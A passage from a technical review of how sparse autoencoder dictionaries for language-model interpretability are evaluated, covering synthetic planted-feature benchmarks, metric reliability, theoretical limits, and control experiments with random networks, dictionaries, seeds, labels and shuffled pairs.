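| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | A | 16 | 20 | 16 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.8, 0.6, 0 | A | 30 | 20 | 15 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0, 0.6, 0.8 | C | 12 | 10 | 9 | 0.82 |

The best one-to-one matching assigns latent 1 to A, latent 2 to B and latent 3 to C, which gives an MCC of (1 + 0.6 + 0.8)/3 = 0.80. If two latents could share a feature, latent 2 would be matched to A and the average would rise to 0.87, although no latent represents B well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso allow sharing for F1, comparing each latent with its nearest feature. The mean F1 in this example is 0.77, which leaves out the missing B.

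The MCC can fail to detect an imposed latent in a guided dictionary. If there are more latents than planted features, the surplus latents aren't matched to any feature and don't affect the score, and an imposed latent could be among them.

### Reconstruction and recovery on SynthSAEBench

The standard SynthSAEBench model has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. 10,880 of the features belong to 128 trees in which each parent has four mutually exclusive children. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend dictionaries of 4,096 latents because they expect any dictionary for a language model to have fewer latents than the model has features.

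They trained five types of SAE at several levels of sparsity. Matryoshka SAEs had the best recovery scores (MCC and F1) despite reconstructing the activations poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed them best but had poor recovery scores. (Anton Korznikov and colleagues have trained dictionaries that reconstruct well yet recover almost no planted features.) Stronger correlations between features improved reconstruction for most types of SAE but slightly lowered F1, probably because one latent can cover a mixture of features that appear together.

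The best Matryoshka SAE reached an F1 of about 0.88, while linear probes trained on the true labels averaged 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features. The activations therefore contain enough information to detect these features more accurately than the dictionaries do. Changing the number of active latents didn't close the gap. With too few, a dictionary misses features that are present (low recall), and with too many, latents activate when their features are absent (low precision).

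A Matching Pursuit SAE chooses its latents one at a time. It takes the latent whose direction best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on what is left. Suppose the planted directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and only the first two features are active, each with strength 1. The activation is then (1, 1). Matching Pursuit chooses the latent for the third direction, which reconstructs the activation exactly, but the code misses both active features and includes one that is absent.

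Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a related problem in training. When they reduced the number of dimensions so that features overlapped more, Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed their inputs better, while the other SAEs did worse. But the MCC and F1 scores of the Matching Pursuit SAEs fell. The researchers conclude that a more flexible encoder can exploit accidental overlaps between features.

Flexibility doesn't always have this effect. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the encoder with repeated adjustments in which latents that explain the same part of an activation compete. It also changes how the dictionary is trained, so that rare features aren't learned more slowly than common ones. On SynthSAEBench, the method learned more accurate directions than the SAEs it was compared with, and its advantage grew as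 features overlapped more.

They also prove that a one-step encoder can't generally compute the exact probability that a feature is present if its direction partly overlaps with another's. The encoder reduces the activation to a single number per latent, and it's impossible to tell from that number how much of the evidence another feature already explains. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports that recomputing each sample's code with the dictionary fixed improves recovery of the features' strengths. But a better encoder alone isn't enough. Vafaii and colleagues cite experiments by Barin-Pacela and colleagues in which iterative inference on an SAE's dictionary still left a recovery gap.

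A planted benchmark also provides a clear target to optimise. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (2026), by one of SynthSAEBench's developers, describes having Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 try to improve the benchmark score. With some human hints, Claude raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.97 and MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. The developer suspects that some of the gain is specific to this synthetic model. The most original change, a partial second encoding step, seemed to fail on language models at the setting that worked best on the benchmark.

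The MCC couldn't have risen much further. When the developer gave a 4,096-latent decoder the true feature strengths, the MCC reached only about 0.87, probably because the decoder has to reconstruct 16,384 features with 4,096 directions. Each direction therefore absorbs some of the missing features that tend to occur with its own. As a result, a latent can be active at almost exactly the right times even though its direction steers towards several features at once.

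### Do the usual metrics track recovery?

Researchers who study real models have to use indirect metrics. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used the planted features to test some of these metrics, taken from SAEBench, a standard suite of tests for SAEs.

*Sparse probing* measures how well a classifier can detect a concept from a few latents. *Targeted Probe Perturbation* (TPP) ablates the latents for one class, such as a profession, and compares the loss of accuracy in that class's probe with the loss in probes for related classes. *Spurious Correlation Removal* (SCR) trains a probe on data in which two properties always occur together. It then ablates the latents for the unwanted property and measures how much of the probe's bias disappears.

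Chanin built synthetic versions of all three and applied them to 35 SAEs of five types. The table shows each metric's rank correlation with the two recovery scores, where +1 means the metric ranks the dictionaries in the same order as the recovery score.

| Metric | Latents used or ablated | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, combinations of features | 16 | +0.87 | +0.51 |
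| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing does best, but its test for single features is too easy, because almost every trained SAE exceeds 99% accuracy although their MCC ranges from 0.56 to 0.79. SCR has a more basic fault, which is that 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than a perfect dictionary Chanin built from the planted directions and true strengths, even at the usual setting of 10 latents. On Gemma 2 2B, the 500-latent SCR and TPP scores got worse as the SAEs trained. Chanin recommends against using either SCR or TPP.

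Two other popular metrics have no synthetic version. The label score, which Bhalla and colleagues used for Temporal SAEs, requires latents that a language model can describe in words, and a planted feature has no meaning in language. RAVEL, which tests whether changing latents changes one fact about an entity but not others, requires a network to intervene on.

None of the 35 SAEs used an auxiliary signal, so the good result for sparse probing may not hold for guided dictionaries. A variable's probing score doesn't depend on whether later layers use the variable, so if a signal adds latents for unused variables, the scores for those variables will rise.

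### Theoretical limits

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that a simple SAE generally can't recover all the planted features, even at the optimum. The SAE's encoder uses the same directions as its decoder and has no offset. One of their examples has three features in two dimensions. The first feature has a dimension to itself, and the other two point in opposite directions along the second dimension. If the strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is (0.5, 1.0 − 0.8) = (0.5, 0.2), and the SAE's code is (0.5, 0.2, 0). The second feature, which is the strongest, appears weaker than the first, and the third doesn't appear at all.

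However, strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would produce the same activation. No later layer could tell the two cases apart from this activation, so the network could no longer use the original strengths. In this example, a low recovery score reflects the planted data as much as the dictionary.

The problem disappears when features are extremely sparse. If two opposed features are each active in 1% of samples and independent, then whenever one is active, the other interferes only 1% of the time. Cui and colleagues prove that the SAE recovers every feature in the limit of extreme sparsity, provided that it has enough latents and that any overlapping directions point partly against each other.

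In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) prove that a specific training method recovers all the features if the activations are sparse, non-negative sums of fixed directions and several further conditions hold. The method adjusts each latent's offset during training to control how often the latent is active. Neither proof covers a loss with an auxiliary term, which can move the optimum away from the planted features.

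### Adding time and a readout

SynthSAEBench can't test most guided dictionaries as it stands. It draws every sample independently, so neighbouring samples share no persistent variable that a consistency loss could recover. Its activations also don't feed into any later computation, so an ablation has no output to change.

Adding time is straightforward. Instead of a fresh random number for each feature at every token, the generator can use

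gₜ = ρgₜ₋₁ + √(1 − ρ²)·εₜ

where εₜ is a fresh, normally distributed number with variance 1. The variance of gₜ stays at ρ² + (1 − ρ²) = 1, so the same threshold gives the same firing rate. Only the length of the active stretches changes, and a ρ close to 1 makes them long. The features should have a range of values of ρ, because Luo and colleagues found that persistence in real activations varies widely from feature to feature.

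*Crosscoding Through Time: Sparse Feature Discovery Across Sequence Positions* (2026) introduces temporal crosscoders and TempBench, a benchmark of synthetic and real tasks built for temporal structure. It is a different work from Bayazit and colleagues' similarly titled study of checkpoints. Temporal crosscoders outperformed ordinary SAEs and other temporal dictionaries in both synthetic settings and in two of the four real ones, more than any other design. They also detected backtracking in reasoning at a 40% higher rate than ordinary SAEs and were 15% more effective at inducing it.

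The synthetic results are good evidence that these dictionaries can find temporal structure when it is there. The steering result also shows that some of the directions affect a real network. A different kind of test is needed to find out whether a temporal dictionary also learns latents for persistent variables that the network ignores.

### Networks trained on formal languages

Unlike synthetic activations, a small trained network has a readout. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on three artificial languages: matched brackets of two kinds, arithmetic expressions with the operator first, and a fragment of English grammar. More than 99% of the strings the networks generated were valid, so the networks had learned the rules.

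The researchers then trained SAEs on the output of the first layer. Those with a TopK rule often contained latents that matched variables in the grammars. In the bracket language, one latent was active when the number of open brackets exceeded a threshold. In the arithmetic language, one was active when a string needed exactly one more expression to be complete. In English, the SAEs had latents for each part of speech.

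To test whether the networks used these latents, Menon and colleagues fixed a latent's value while the network generated text. They gave the arithmetic network unfinished strings that needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions and set the "one more" latent to a large negative value, to zero, or to a large positive value. The network still generated the correct number of expressions every time. Changing the latent for adjectives also had almost no effect on the English network, although in this grammar only a noun can follow an adjective.

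The arithmetic network must keep track of the missing expressions, since it generates the right number. The latent may be one of several copies of this information, or the second layer may recompute the number from earlier tokens. Researchers can investigate by looking for the variable without a dictionary. In *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Singh (2026) trains a probe for nesting depth and removes the corresponding component from the activations while the network runs. If removing a probe's direction changes the output but removing a latent does not, the dictionary has missed the direction that affects the output.

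The results also depended heavily on details of the SAE. For the arithmetic language, the networks still produced valid strings more than 99% of the time when reconstructions from some TopK SAEs replaced the activations. When the same activations were normalised differently, this fell to 0%.

Menon and colleagues then added an auxiliary signal meant to favour latents that affect the output. It pairs each token with the token in the same sequence that has the most similar code. If l₁ and l₂ are the two codes, g is everything from the decoder to the network's output, and m is a random number between 0 and 1, the signal penalises the difference between

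g(m·l₁ + (1 − m)·l₂) and m·g(l₁) + (1 − m)·g(l₂)

Mixing the codes should mix the outputs in the same proportion. Some latents now had the expected effects. For example, raising the adjective latent produced more nouns, although large changes also made many sentences ungrammatical.

But training with this signal produced such latents only for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, and produced none in the other two languages. The formula may explain this, because the penalty is always zero when g is linear. With g(l) = l² and codes of 0 and 2, the output for an even mixture is 1 while the average output is 2, so the penalty is not zero. The signal therefore favours features that affect the output in a nearly linear way. In this grammar, what may follow an adjective, verb or adverb is the same everywhere, whereas what may follow a noun depends on whether it is a subject or an object. To distinguish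 the two, the network has to use its attention layer, which is far from linear. Menon and colleagues accept this explanation and expect any causal signal to have a bias of its own.

### A decoy test for guided dictionaries

With time and a readout in place, a researcher can plant the situation that guided dictionaries are most likely to get wrong. The activation at token t is

xₜ = vₜa + sₜb + other features + noise

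where a and b are orthogonal directions of length one. The variable v changes quickly, and the readout uses it: yₜ = a · xₜ. The variable s is the *decoy*. It stays constant throughout a text, and because b is orthogonal to a, it has no effect on y. The other features should have no component along a, or the readout will use them too.

This version suits a consistency loss. To test labels, the researcher can give the dictionary the values of s as labels. To test pairs, the members of each pair should differ in s. In every case, the researcher trains dictionaries with the weight α of the auxiliary signal at zero and at several higher values, each with several random seeds. For each dictionary, the report should give

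- the highest cosine between any latent and a, and the F1 of that latent for v;
- the same two scores for b and s;
- the change in y when the researcher ablates each of the two latents.

It's important not to average the recovery scores for used variables and decoys. In the earlier calculation with one latent, a topic and an operation, suppose that later layers use only the operation, so the topic is a decoy. As α rises past 0.29, recovery of the operation falls from 1 to 0 and recovery of the topic rises from 0 to 1, but the average stays at 0.5. In a benchmark with thousands of features, this change would hardly affect the MCC.

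| Used variable, as α rises | Decoy, as α rises | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Rises | The signal adds an imposed latent but displaces nothing |
| Falls | Rises | The signal replaces a used feature with an imposed one |
| Rises | Steady | The signal helps to find what the readout uses |
| Rises | Rises | The signal improves recovery whether or not the readout uses a variable |

The result will depend on the number of latents, because a dictionary with spare latents can represent both variables. It will also depend on the decoy's strength and number of values. Under Bhalla and colleagues' loss, a decoy with eight values lowers the loss more than one with two, so the dictionary is more likely to learn it. A useful control keeps the decoy's direction, strength and firing rate but shuffles its values across tokens. If the dictionary still recovers the decoy, its persistence across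 tokens isn't the reason.

The researcher can also change the readout to y = b · x, so that the output depends on the slow variable. As in the earlier calculation, dictionaries trained only on activations and the order in which they occur stay the same, and only the scores swap. The result of a test with a single readout therefore depends mostly on whether the researcher made the used variable fast or slow.

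Researchers can plant four variables: one slow and used, one slow and ignored, one fast and used, and one fast and ignored. This separates the effect of speed from the effect of use. A consistency loss should favour both slow variables about equally if they have the same strength and firing rate. If a method recovers used variables better than ignored ones of the same speed, it is responding to use.

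In another version, the decoy correlates with the used variable v. Suppose both are either 0 or 1, and v is 1 in 60% of the samples with the decoy and 40% of the others. By the earlier formula for correlates, the direction for a decoy label is then b + 0.2a. Its cosine with b is 0.98, which is almost perfect, but ablating the latent still changes the output, as in the legal text example (here by 0.2 when the latent's value is 1). This gives researchers an idea of how large an effect in a real network could come from a correlate alone.

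No published test seems to vary α and report recovery of a used variable and a decoy separately. The experiment should take little compute, since SynthSAEBench generates 100 million samples in about five minutes on one graphics processor, and an SAE takes 15 to 20 minutes to train.

### Does planting features assume the answer?

The main objection to synthetic data is that researchers build the disputed assumption into them. If a researcher constructs activations from sparse sums of fixed directions, a method that looks for such sums has an advantage. Success shows that the method works if the theory is true, but it doesn't show that language models fit the theory.

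Chanin and Garriga-Alonso answer that passing their benchmark is a minimum requirement. They argue that an SAE that fails when its assumptions hold is unlikely to succeed when they may not. They acknowledge that some features of a language model don't lie along single directions, and that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to include in the benchmark.

The argument is strongest for faults that appear across many settings, because a single failure may come from planted data that are harder than real data in some respect. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that features in their benchmark overlap as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B, and nobody knows whether such a model's real number of features is close to that.

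The objection applies less to the decoy test because it compares dictionaries trained on the same data with different values of α. But the experimenter gives the decoy its own neat direction, which an unused variable in a real network might not have.

Networks that follow a known algorithm partly solve this problem. For example, Tracr, which David Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023, compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know where each variable is and which later steps use it. But compiled networks usually give variables separate directions, so they lack the overlap that makes dictionaries necessary.

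The other approach is to train a network on a process with a known best solution. *Markovian Circuit Tracing for Transformer State Dynamics* (Abdullah X, 2026) uses *hidden Markov models*, in which an unseen state changes at random from step to step and influences which symbol appears. A formula gives the best possible prediction at each step, and the paper's small transformers came very close to it, with an average excess loss of 0.0138. The formula also gives the correct prediction when the state is forced to a different value, so researchers can check the result of an intervention on a latent against it.

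These networks process inputs over time and use their features in later computation, and nobody chose their feature directions. They also test the sparsity assumption, because a good prediction depends on the probability of every possible state. With three states, those probabilities might be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so a dictionary with one latent per state would have all three active. Good predictions don't prove that the network computes these probabilities the way the formula does, so its method remains uncertain.

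Such a network can also have a decoy. Suppose each symbol is red or black, the colour stays the same throughout a sequence, and training rewards the network for predicting the next symbol but not its colour. The colour is then a slow feature that is useless for the task, much like the tense that Ravichander and colleagues could still decode from their sentence encoders.

The researcher would first check that a probe can read the colour from the activations and that changing the colour doesn't affect the predictions. They would then train dictionaries with and without a consistency loss to see whether latents for colour appear, and whether they replace latents for the hidden state. Here the researcher chooses only the task, and training determines whether and how the network represents the colour.

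## Control experiments on real models

Nobody planted the features in a real language model, but researchers can still test a method by applying it where what they are looking for is absent. If the method finds it there too, then finding it in the original model was weak evidence that the model has it.

### Random networks

A transformer with random weights has learned nothing about language. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on such networks, using the Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They made three random versions of each model:

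- the model as it was before its first training step;
- the trained model with every weight matrix replaced by Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained token vectors left in place.

They also ran the trained model on noise, giving each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

They measured interpretability with a version of the label score on 100 latents per dictionary. In this version, a language model reads a latent's description and judges whether marked tokens in a text activated the latent. On Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained model and the random versions overlapped across the layers, while the scores for the noise input stayed near chance. The random versions' reconstruction measures were also broadly closer to the trained model's than to those for the noise input.

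The likely reason is that the input is already structured. If a token's vector x is a sparse sum Dz of feature directions, a random matrix W turns it into Wx = (WD)z, which has the same sparse code z but different directions. A dictionary can then find a latent for "Tuesday" even though the network is untrained. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues also found that random two-layer networks can make their inputs easier to encode sparsely. They leave open which effect matters more.

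There were exceptions. The gap between trained and random networks was wider for the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had found that interpretability scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Adam Karvonen and colleagues, working on chess, found that SAEs extracted much more structure from trained networks than from random ones.

Heap and colleagues also found that large trained models differed from random ones in the entropy of the tokens that activate a latent. This entropy is 0 for a latent that responds to a single word and about 2.1 for one that responds equally to eight. It rose with depth in the trained models but tended to be lower in the random ones, whose latents mostly detected one or a few words. They don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from training. According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on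 the recent SAE*, other interpretability researchers accepted the results but thought the automated description method partly explained them.

This control is especially relevant to context features. Before training, an attention layer typically spreads its attention almost evenly over the earlier tokens, so it adds something like a running average of their vectors to the activation. An average that includes "herbicide" and "chlorophyll" indicates biology. A consistency loss could therefore find a slowly changing, topic-like variable even in an untrained network.

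Nobody seems to have trained a Temporal SAE on a random network. If its high-level latents identified exam subjects about as well as those from a trained network, the probe results of Bhalla and colleagues could come from vocabulary and architecture alone. If they did much worse, vocabulary and architecture alone couldn't explain the results, but this still wouldn't show that the trained network uses the topic, because training can create variables that later layers ignore. Equal scores wouldn't show that the trained network ignores the topic either, because it may have learned to use the same average.

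### Random dictionaries

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the network and randomised the dictionary. They began with synthetic data with known features, where each sample was a sum of about 20 directions from a set of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. They gave each SAE the correct number of latents and sparsity.

When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK latent. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. When some features were much more common than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three types recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

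TopK's success shows that the equal-frequency data contained enough information to find the features. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. The result is a little surprising, because the number of active features varied from sample to sample (20 on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.5), which should suit BatchTopK better. The failures may therefore have as much to do with training as with the sparsity rules. On SynthSAEBench, their Matryoshka SAEs also recovered features worst, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's had recovered them best. The results show that an SAE can reconstruct its input well while recovering almost none of the features, but they don't measure how often this happens in language models.

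The experiments on real activations compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions. The first has a decoder fixed at random directions. The second has a fixed random encoder, so training can change only the thresholds and the decoder. In the third, called soft-frozen, each decoder direction can move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table shows BatchTopK results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 160 active latents per token. The causal editing figures are RAVEL scores.

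| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probe, one latent | Probe, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Fixed decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Fixed encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Descriptions of the soft-frozen latents scored 0.88 for accuracy, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained latents. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual metrics aren't enough to establish that a dictionary has learned meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

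The conclusion is sound, but the claim that the restricted versions "match" trained SAEs is too strong, because no single version does so on every measure. The fixed decoder comes close on one-latent probes but does badly on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse. Across three layers of two models, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for one-latent probes and 20 of 30 for editing. Small probing gaps are also hard to interpret. When Chanin repeated a one-latent probing test on one Gemma dictionary with different seeds, the spread implied that differences below about 0.035 between single runs are unreliable.

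The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random starting direction r can be written as 0.8r + 0.6u, where u is any direction orthogonal to r. Training can choose u, so the latent can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a real feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The encoder is unconstrained, so the latent can also be active exactly when the feature is present. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit to 0.95, which leaves up to 0.31 for u, explained variance fell to 0.69 but the editing score fell only to 0.68. The metrics evidently tolerate badly aligned directions.

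The editing score is also flawed. It averages how well an edit changes the intended fact and how well it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing could score about 0.5, and near-ties around that level are not very informative. One restricted dictionary for Llama 3 8B had an explained variance of zero and probes at chance, yet it scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE.

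There seems to be no published rebuttal, but a later experiment suggests that learned features do help on some tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) replaces a trained encoder with a random one that has the same 131,072 latents and nearly the same average number of active latents. Under a rule set in advance, the paper would keep its title only if the trained dictionary was significantly ahead in at least 12 of 16 comparisons, and it met that threshold. On biomedical matching tasks, the trained dictionary led by 0.10 to 0.13 in mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right match always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The comparison was slightly unfair to the random encoder, because 11% of its latents were never active in a calibration sample and a typical input activated only 50.

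The restricted version of a guided dictionary should keep the auxiliary signal. Suppose a researcher freezes the decoder directions of Yang and colleagues' slots at random values and trains the rest as before. Slot accuracy could remain perfect, because it depends only on the encoder's values. Swaps should fail, because they move activations along the decoder's directions. A result that disappears under this control can't be due to the dictionary's size and sparsity alone, but the learned directions could still reflect a correlate of the label.

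### Random seeds

Paulo and Belrose compare two dictionaries that differ only in their random seed by pairing their latents one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity. They count a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both have the same partner, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7. The 30% figure for Llama 3 8B came from dictionaries with about 131,000 latents. For dictionaries with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M, 42% were shared, and across nine runs about 35% of a dictionary's latents had no partner in any other run.

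Larger dictionaries and a greater number of active latents reduced agreement, while longer training increased it. Some unshared latents had accurate descriptions, including one that was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose therefore regard a dictionary as a useful way to divide up activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

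Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2. They call a latent stable if a similar direction appears in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if one appears in at most 5%. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable. Removing stable latents damaged GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. When they trained dictionaries on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, but descriptions of the latents could still score well for interpretability. Checking agreement between seeds can therefore reveal a failure that interpretability scores miss.

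Latents that differ between runs are not always noise. The unstable latents of different runs lay in roughly the same subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with planted features, some of which shared a two-dimensional plane. Each run found the plane but divided it differently, so a given latent for those features reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs.

An auxiliary signal can remove such disagreement between runs by favoring one division of the variables. In the earlier example with a topic, an operation and two latents, different runs may learn different mixtures of the two variables. Adding a small penalty on change can then lead every run to put the topic in the first latent. If the later layers use only the sum of the two variables, the runs will agree on a pair of latents, but neither latent will represent that sum.

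In the extreme case, the decoder is fixed at the same random directions in every run, so the decoders agree 100% and none of that agreement comes from the network. Sharing a random seed can have a similar effect by accident. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, and they suspect this contributed to another group's success in matching latents between neighbouring layers.

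Ordinary constraints have a similar effect. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, 81% of latents were stable with an L1 penalty, but explained variance was 0.83, compared with 0.89 for TopK at about the same sparsity. The common threshold for counting two latents as the same, a cosine of 0.7, is also generous. It allows an angle of about 45 degrees, so a latent for position would match one for an even mixture of position and colour.

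High agreement between runs rules out an accident of initialisation, but not the influence of anything the runs share, including the training text, the sparsity rule and the signal. A more useful number is the agreement between runs with the real signal minus the agreement between runs with a false one.

### Random labels

False signals have a longer history in research on probes. A powerful probe can memorise the right answers, so high accuracy may reflect the probe more than the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, therefore gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

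On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, a gap (called selectivity) of 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored about the same on the real labels (97.3%) but reached 92.8% on the random ones, so its selectivity was 4.5 points. Comparing layers also became harder, since the first layer had slightly higher accuracy but the second was more selective. The second may be more selective because word identity is easier to read from the first.

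*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random-label task doesn't resemble language, since "love" must have the same label whether it is a noun or a verb, and that the best strategy is pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that prompts the model for the label scored 94% on real parts of speech and 74% on random ones. This gap was the smallest of the methods tested, so the method looked the least selective, which contradicted the study's other tests. The study questions the assumption that a network's activations can't help with random labels. Selectivity is therefore best used to compare methods on the same activations.

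For a dictionary with labelled slots, the procedure could be as follows:

1. Give each of Yang and colleagues' 1,000 people one of the six slot labels at random, and use it for every question about that person.
2. Train the dictionary with the same loss, weights and number of steps as before.
3. Measure slot accuracy on new wordings of questions about the same people.

If the random slots reached 85%, the real slots' 91% would mostly show that the loss can impose almost any grouping of questions. If the random slots stayed near chance (17%), memorisation would be a poor explanation for the 91%. In either case, the real slots could still be tracking something that correlates with the intended categories, such as the kind of answer a question requires.

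Researchers can also randomize labels in a way that preserves their correlation with a suspected confound. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, trained probes on activations from step-by-step reasoning to predict whether inserting an activation into a run without reasoning would produce the right answer. Position is a confound here because later steps may be closer to the answer. To test for it, a researcher could shuffle the real labels among activations at the same position. This preserves the relationship between label and position, so a probe that predicts the real labels no better than the shuffled ones has probably learned only position.

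The same shuffle would work for topic labels. The researcher would swap labels between documents from the same source, so that the false labels still correlate with the source but not with the topic. If a latent still appears with the shuffled labels, it doesn't depend on the topic.

### Shuffled pairs and shuffled order

A contrastive loss has no labels to randomise, so the researcher can instead change what the members of a pair have in common. The table lists three false partners that a token could be paired with when training a Temporal SAE.

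| Partner for a token | Same document | Nearly the same position | Same local context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token (real signal) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Random token of the same text | Yes | No | No |
| Token at the previous position in another text | No | Yes | No |
| Random token of another text | No | No | No |

The researcher trains a dictionary with each kind of partner, and one without the contrastive loss, using several seeds for each, then looks for the real dictionary's high-level latents in the others. A latent that also appears when partners share only their position can satisfy the loss without topic or local context. One that appears with random partners from the same text doesn't depend on word order, but it could still mark the topic, the author or the website.

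Training with random partners from other texts has a different effect from switching the loss off. Every candidate in the batch is equally likely to be the "match", so the loss is lowest on average when all similarities are equal, which pushes the high-level latents towards the same code for every token. A researcher whose only control is a dictionary trained with random partners could mistake the harm from the false signal for a benefit of the real signal, so a control dictionary trained without the loss is essential.

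Shuffling pairs of texts can also fail to remove the contrast. If each curt reply is paired with a random polite reply, every pair still goes from curt to polite, and a politeness latent may well survive. The researcher also has to mix the two groups, so that a pair is as likely to go from polite to curt as from curt to polite. Sparse Shift Autoencoders can record changes in either direction, so for them it's better to pair polite replies with polite ones and curt with curt. A latent that still appears doesn't depend on the intended contrast, while one that disappears could depend on politeness or on anything that changed with it, such as length.

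For dictionaries that read several tokens, the researcher can shuffle the order before or after the network runs. Shuffling the text first, as Luo and colleagues did with whole sentences, also changes the activations themselves. Running the network on normal text and then shuffling its activations changes only the order in which the dictionary receives them. If a dictionary trained on shuffled activations has the same "event" latents, those latents don't depend on the sequence of events. If they disappear, the dictionary depends on order, though the network may not.

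### Measuring position, document and label directly

A researcher can also measure what each latent follows. The procedure starts with new texts of equal length, each with a known source and topic. The researcher records a latent's value f at every position t of every text c and splits it into averages, much like the earlier division of activations into position and context:

f(c, t) = μ + p(t) + d(c) + r(c, t)

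Here μ is the overall average, p(t) is what position adds, d(c) is what the document adds, and r is the rest. Because every document covers every position, the variances of p, d, and r add up to the latent's total variance.

The researcher regresses the document part d(c) on topic and source, first separately and then together. Topic would add nothing to a regression that already included document identity, because topic is constant within a document.

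For example, suppose position accounts for 15% of a latent's variance and document for 50%. Topic alone explains 30 of those 50 points, source alone explains 25, and the two together explain 35. Topic adds 10 points beyond source, and source adds 5 beyond topic.

| What accounts for the variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Position | 15% |
| Topic only | 10% |
| Source only | 5% |
| Topic or source, impossible to separate | 20% |
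| Other differences between documents | 15% |
| Changes within documents | 35% |

An annotator who saw this latent active throughout legal texts would probably label it "law", but only a tenth of its variance is clearly due to topic. Another 20 percentage points can't be divided between topic and source, because some sources cover some topics more than others. More statistical analysis won't separate the two, so the researcher needs texts in which topic and source vary independently, such as court reports and cookery columns from the same newspaper.

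Many latents are zero on most tokens, so the analysis should also cover whether a latent is active at all. In a dictionary of 16,000 latents, a test with a 1% false alarm rate will flag about 160 by chance, so the researcher should choose latents using one set of texts and measure them on another.

The next step is to repeat the measurement with α at zero and at several higher values. If a latent is present at α = 0 with nearly the same direction, the signal didn't create it. If the document share rises with α while the topic-only share stays flat, the signal is making latents better at recognising documents but not at representing topics. A latent that appears only at higher α is ambiguous, since the signal may have imposed it or uncovered something the plain dictionary missed.

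Each value of α needs several seeds, because a trend across single runs could easily be noise. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each, and on several common metrics a different variant came first with each seed.

Changing the signal is more informative than changing the seed. A researcher might train one dictionary with neighbouring tokens, one with topic labels, and one with pairs of texts that differ in topic. If all three contain a latent with the same direction, the bias of any one signal probably doesn't explain it. But if legal texts in the training data come mostly from one website, all three signals could lead to a latent for that website.

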